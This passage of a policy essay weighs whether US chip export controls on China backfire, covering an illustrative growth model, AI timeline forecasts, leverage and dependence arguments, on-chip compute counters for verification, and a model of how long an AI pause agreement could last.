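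The captive market may also be smaller than critics suppose. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), another ITIF paper, estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year after a complete break with China in semiconductors. Chinese companies would gain only about $9 billion, while South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would gain about $62 billion between them. The forecast covers all chips and only one year, so it leaves out what Chinese companies might learn from their new customers. If the allies joined the ban, Chinese companies would probably win more of the business, but their customers would also have to go without more of the chips they need.

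### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and do not describe China. A state imports 5 units of computing power in year 0 and makes 1 unit itself. If the supplier keeps selling, imports grow by 30 percent a year and home production by 60 percent. If the supplier refuses, imports stop at once, but home production doubles every year because local chipmakers now have all the customers.

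After *t* years, the supplied state gets 5 × 1.3^t + 1.6^t units a year and the refused state gets 2^t. The last column of the table shows a weaker response, in which refusal raises the annual growth of home production only from 60 to 70 percent.

| Year | Supplied state | Refused state, output doubling | Refused state, output growing 70 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 2 | 1.7 |
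| 3 | 15.1 | 8 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 29.1 | 32 | 14.2 |
| 7 | 58.2 | 128 | 41.0 |
| 10 | 178.9 | 1,024 | 201.6 |

If its output doubles each year, the refused state gets more new computing power than the supplied state from year 5. Its accumulated total stays lower until year 7, when it reaches 255 units against 189. The later date matters more if chips stay in use for many years. If output grows by 70 percent a year instead, the refused state overtakes the supplied state in new computing power in year 10 and in accumulated total in year 12. If the refusal does not raise growth, the refused state never catches up, because it makes the same amount as the supplied state but imports nothing.

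The result therefore depends mostly on how much extra growth the refusal causes. Halving the imports in year 0 brings the yearly crossing forward by only one year, and raising import growth from 30 to 50 percent delays it by two.

Nobody has measured this extra growth for China, where the government was already paying for chipmaking before the controls. In the example, the refused state can also expand its factories as fast as its customers demand. SMIC cannot do that, because it depends on foreign machines. A supplier that refuses both chips and machines gives local chipmakers more customers but makes it harder for them to increase production.

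### When the most important systems might arrive

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts earlier several times in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo changed his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. The group moved its dates slightly earlier again in a later update.

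The group made a larger change in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab.

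The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives much later dates for a broad milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If this happens before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a very good forecasting record) expects it in 2047. Both groups answered in April and May 2026, so their dates may be earlier now.

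The same people expected faster progress on software. The median superforecaster gave even odds that by 2028 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80 percent success. Much of the disagreement with the AI Futures Project may therefore be about how quickly software progress spreads to all other occupations.

In the invented example, if the refusal began in 2027 and the refused state's output doubled every year, it would have about a quarter of the supplied state's new computing power in 2028. Its yearly supply would overtake the supplied state's in 2032, or in 2037 if output grew by 70 percent a year. At either growth rate, the refusal would have worked if decisive AI came in 2027 or 2028, but the refused state would have been ahead for at least a decade if it came in 2047. How strongly the refused state responds to the refusal matters most if decisive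 AI arrives in the 2030s.

No real industry keeps doubling for twenty years, so the example is a poor guide to the 2040s. AI forecasts are also unstable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that several AI Futures researchers moved their AGI dates later during 2025, before Kokotajlo and a colleague moved theirs earlier in 2026. An export control takes years to affect factories, and opinion about when AI will matter can reverse in the meantime.

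An early date also helps the supplier only if it can turn a lead in computing power into something lasting. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that competitors will probably catch up quickly with first movers in AI. The short lag of Chinese models supports this so far. The lag may grow if labs use AI to do their research, because a lab with more chips can run more AI researchers. China's present chip shortage may also limit how widely it can use its models. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model in 2025, presumably because it could not serve all its users. But more chips would have done little for badly run data centres, and Chris Miller cites media reports that as many as 80 percent of China's AI chips may have been idle, largely in such centres.

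### Controls that are too strict or too lax

Most export controls fall between free trade and complete refusal. *Export controls and strategic adaptation in global supply chains* (Yoon, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model how a supplier and a rival respond to each other's choices. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, very strict controls in the model can speed up the rival's own innovation, while very lax ones let the rival keep getting around them. Controls work best when governments adjust enforcement to these responses and companies can comply at a manageable cost.

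The model explains why tightening a control might make it less effective, but it does not show whether American controls have reached that point. That depends on how much harder the rival can still try. If China is already trying as hard as it can, as CNAS believes, stricter rules would provoke little extra innovation.

A moderate policy can also combine the faults of both extremes, and Allen says the present partial controls do. In *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, Bloomfield and Gordon (2026) complain that important technology leaks to China while the rules weaken American companies' incentive to invest.

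*A Model of the Chip War* (Park, 2021) uses a different mechanism, in which less productive companies enter the market after a government cuts off a key supply. The sanction backfires unless almost all companies, old and new, cooperate with it. This resembles the gains foreign toolmakers made in China before their governments joined the American controls.

Ma, Wang and Zhu (2026) fitted a model to data on trade and patent citations and reached a different result. In their model, American controls slow technological progress in both countries. China receives much less foreign knowledge, and American companies do less research. This result is hard to reconcile with a strong backfire, but it does not show that the American lead grows, because the lead depends on which country slows down more. The result is also compatible with the rise in patents after the 2007 rule, since Chinese companies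 could do more research of their own and still learn less overall.

### Whether selling chips keeps China dependent

Some opponents of the controls want to sell China slightly outdated chips so that its programmers keep using Nvidia's CUDA software instead of improving Huawei's. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* describes and disputes this argument.

For years the argument was right about Chinese companies. They kept buying Nvidia's chips, even the weakened ones, despite the subsidies for Chinese chipmakers, because the hardware was better and they knew the software.

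The argument was always less convincing about the Chinese government. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), says that self-reliance was Communist Party doctrine before the chip controls. FDD supports the controls, but ITIF (2025), which criticizes them, describes the government's aims in much the same way, saying that China wants products good enough to replace imports and is seeking at least 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by the end of the decade. The long rise in self-reliance that Chen and Esposito found in Chinese patents also appears in the technologies the American government considers critical, although China could buy American technology fairly freely for most of that time.

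The Chinese government's refusal of the H200 is the strongest evidence against the dependence argument. Castro says that Chinese agencies and industry associations often oppose a return to American suppliers. He treats this as proof that the controls backfired, and they did give Beijing a reason for distrust. But this opposition also makes it unlikely that relaxing the controls now would restore the old dependence. The argument might have held for longer if the United States had never threatened to cut anyone off, though the Chinese government could have protected its chipmakers at any time.

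Buying American chips also does not make a country depend on American AI. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* points out that Alibaba's Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the world's most popular family of open-source models. Many users of Chinese open-source models are Western companies that run them on American chips.

For a supplier that wants to keep a customer dependent, selling finished products while withholding the means to make them has a better record than selling everything. Russia did this with India's rocket stages, and ISRO kept flying them for years. The United States has tried roughly the same approach with China since December 2025, offering H200 chips while restricting chipmaking machines. But China has been reluctant to buy the chips, whereas India wanted the stages.

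### What the United States could still withhold

A supplier has leverage when it can win a concession by threatening to stop sales. *Hard Then, Harder Now* identifies this as the idea behind the "underground empire" described by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that American control of key points in finance and technology lets Washington coerce its adversaries. Market share alone is a poor measure of this leverage. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) explains that leverage also depends on how hard it is to switch suppliers, how long customers need to test a substitute, how much they have in stock, and how quickly anyone can build new factories.

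Finished AI chips now give the United States little leverage over the Chinese government. Brookings reports that, according to US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer, chip export controls were not a major topic when Trump met Xi in the spring of 2026. The Chinese government has little reason to make concessions for chips it has told its own companies not to buy. The Soviet Union had a similar problem after 1960, when it had no nuclear help left to withdraw from China.

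But the United States and its allies still supply things China badly needs, including maintenance and parts for lithography machines and rented computing power abroad. Judged by how hard they are to switch away from and how long substitutes take to build, these give suppliers much more leverage than chip sales do. However, a supplier can use them as a threat only once. If Congress banned maintenance, American negotiators could still offer to restore it, but judging by the H200, such an offer loses value once the customer has decided to manage without it.

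China has leverage of its own. Triolo's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes how Beijing answers technology controls by restricting critical minerals, including rare earths. As China replaces American chips, it has less to lose from such a dispute. American manufacturers could reduce their own exposure by finding other sources of rare earths, but they made little progress while Chinese supplies were cheap.

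### A second centre of power

The lead Amodei describes would leave an extremely powerful technology in the hands of one country's government and a few of its companies. Some people therefore see an independent Chinese industry as partly a safeguard. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) generally favour using chips to govern AI, but they list the concentration of power among the risks and warn that controls give other countries a reason to build separate supply chains.

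In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly against AI nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands. They think it would be hard to enforce and would make society more fragile. If most software relied on a handful of models, one flaw could expose all of it, as when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Defences that assume nobody else has powerful AI would also fail suddenly if someone stole a model or an adversary learned to train one. They would rather have many developers and strong defences against misuse.

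Their argument mainly concerns models and companies and applies only partly to rival states. A second supplier could help third countries. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) advises America's partners to be careful about relying on AI systems they do not control, because Washington keeps changing its rules. It argues that AI is more robust when "no single actor controls every layer". So far, however, Huawei has given other countries little alternative. Chris Miller found only one announced deal for its AI chips abroad, covering 3,000 chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement.

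Chinese open-source models have given foreign users a real alternative, and developers have trained most of the best ones on Nvidia chips. Competition among models therefore did not require a separate Chinese chip industry, and a chip shortage could weaken that competition.

Two powerful governments also may not check each other well. Each might deter the other from using AI for blackmail or attack, but neither would protect the other's citizens from surveillance by their own government. Each could also cite the other as a reason to spend less time on safety.

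### Safeguards that need a common supplier

An independent rival would make some safety measures harder to introduce. Engineers have proposed AI chips that count their own calculations, so that inspectors could tell whether someone had trained a larger model than an agreement allowed. As long as a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, governments could require such a counter in every new one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists losing this option among the possible drawbacks of export controls, because the United States could not require the counter in chips that China designs and makes itself.

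Such counters are far from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus four years before enough chips would have them. If work had started in April 2026, when the paper appeared, the counters would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034. They are enforceable because chipmaking is concentrated, which the paper projects will last until between 2032 and 2036. Denial could shorten that period by speeding up Chinese chipmaking, or lengthen it by keeping the best machines out of China.

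Safeguards may drive buyers away. The proposed Chip Security Act would require American companies to verify that exported AI chips stay in authorized places, which could add to the security concerns that Chinese officials raised about the H20. China might accept a monitoring device that both governments designed and could inspect, but it has little reason to trust one that only the United States controls.

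Inspectors could still monitor a country that makes its own chips, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat that infrared cameras can detect. But inspectors cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, by power use alone. They would also lose foreign suppliers' sales records as a check on how many chips the country has, as they do when a state makes its own centrifuges.

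These difficulties matter for any agreement to pause AI development. In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their systems, but each could restart in secret. Their stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a secret restart would succeed faster the longer the pause has lasted. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months after two years. A shorter warning time requires more monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. Under Gan's main assumptions, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it makes an agreement impossible from the start.

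A follower with as much computing power as the leader would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An independent chip industry could therefore make a pause harder to sustain, both by narrowing the gap in computing power between the rivals and by making chips harder to count. Denial makes a pause easier to sustain for as long as it keeps the follower short of chips. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as Gan's main example would allow.
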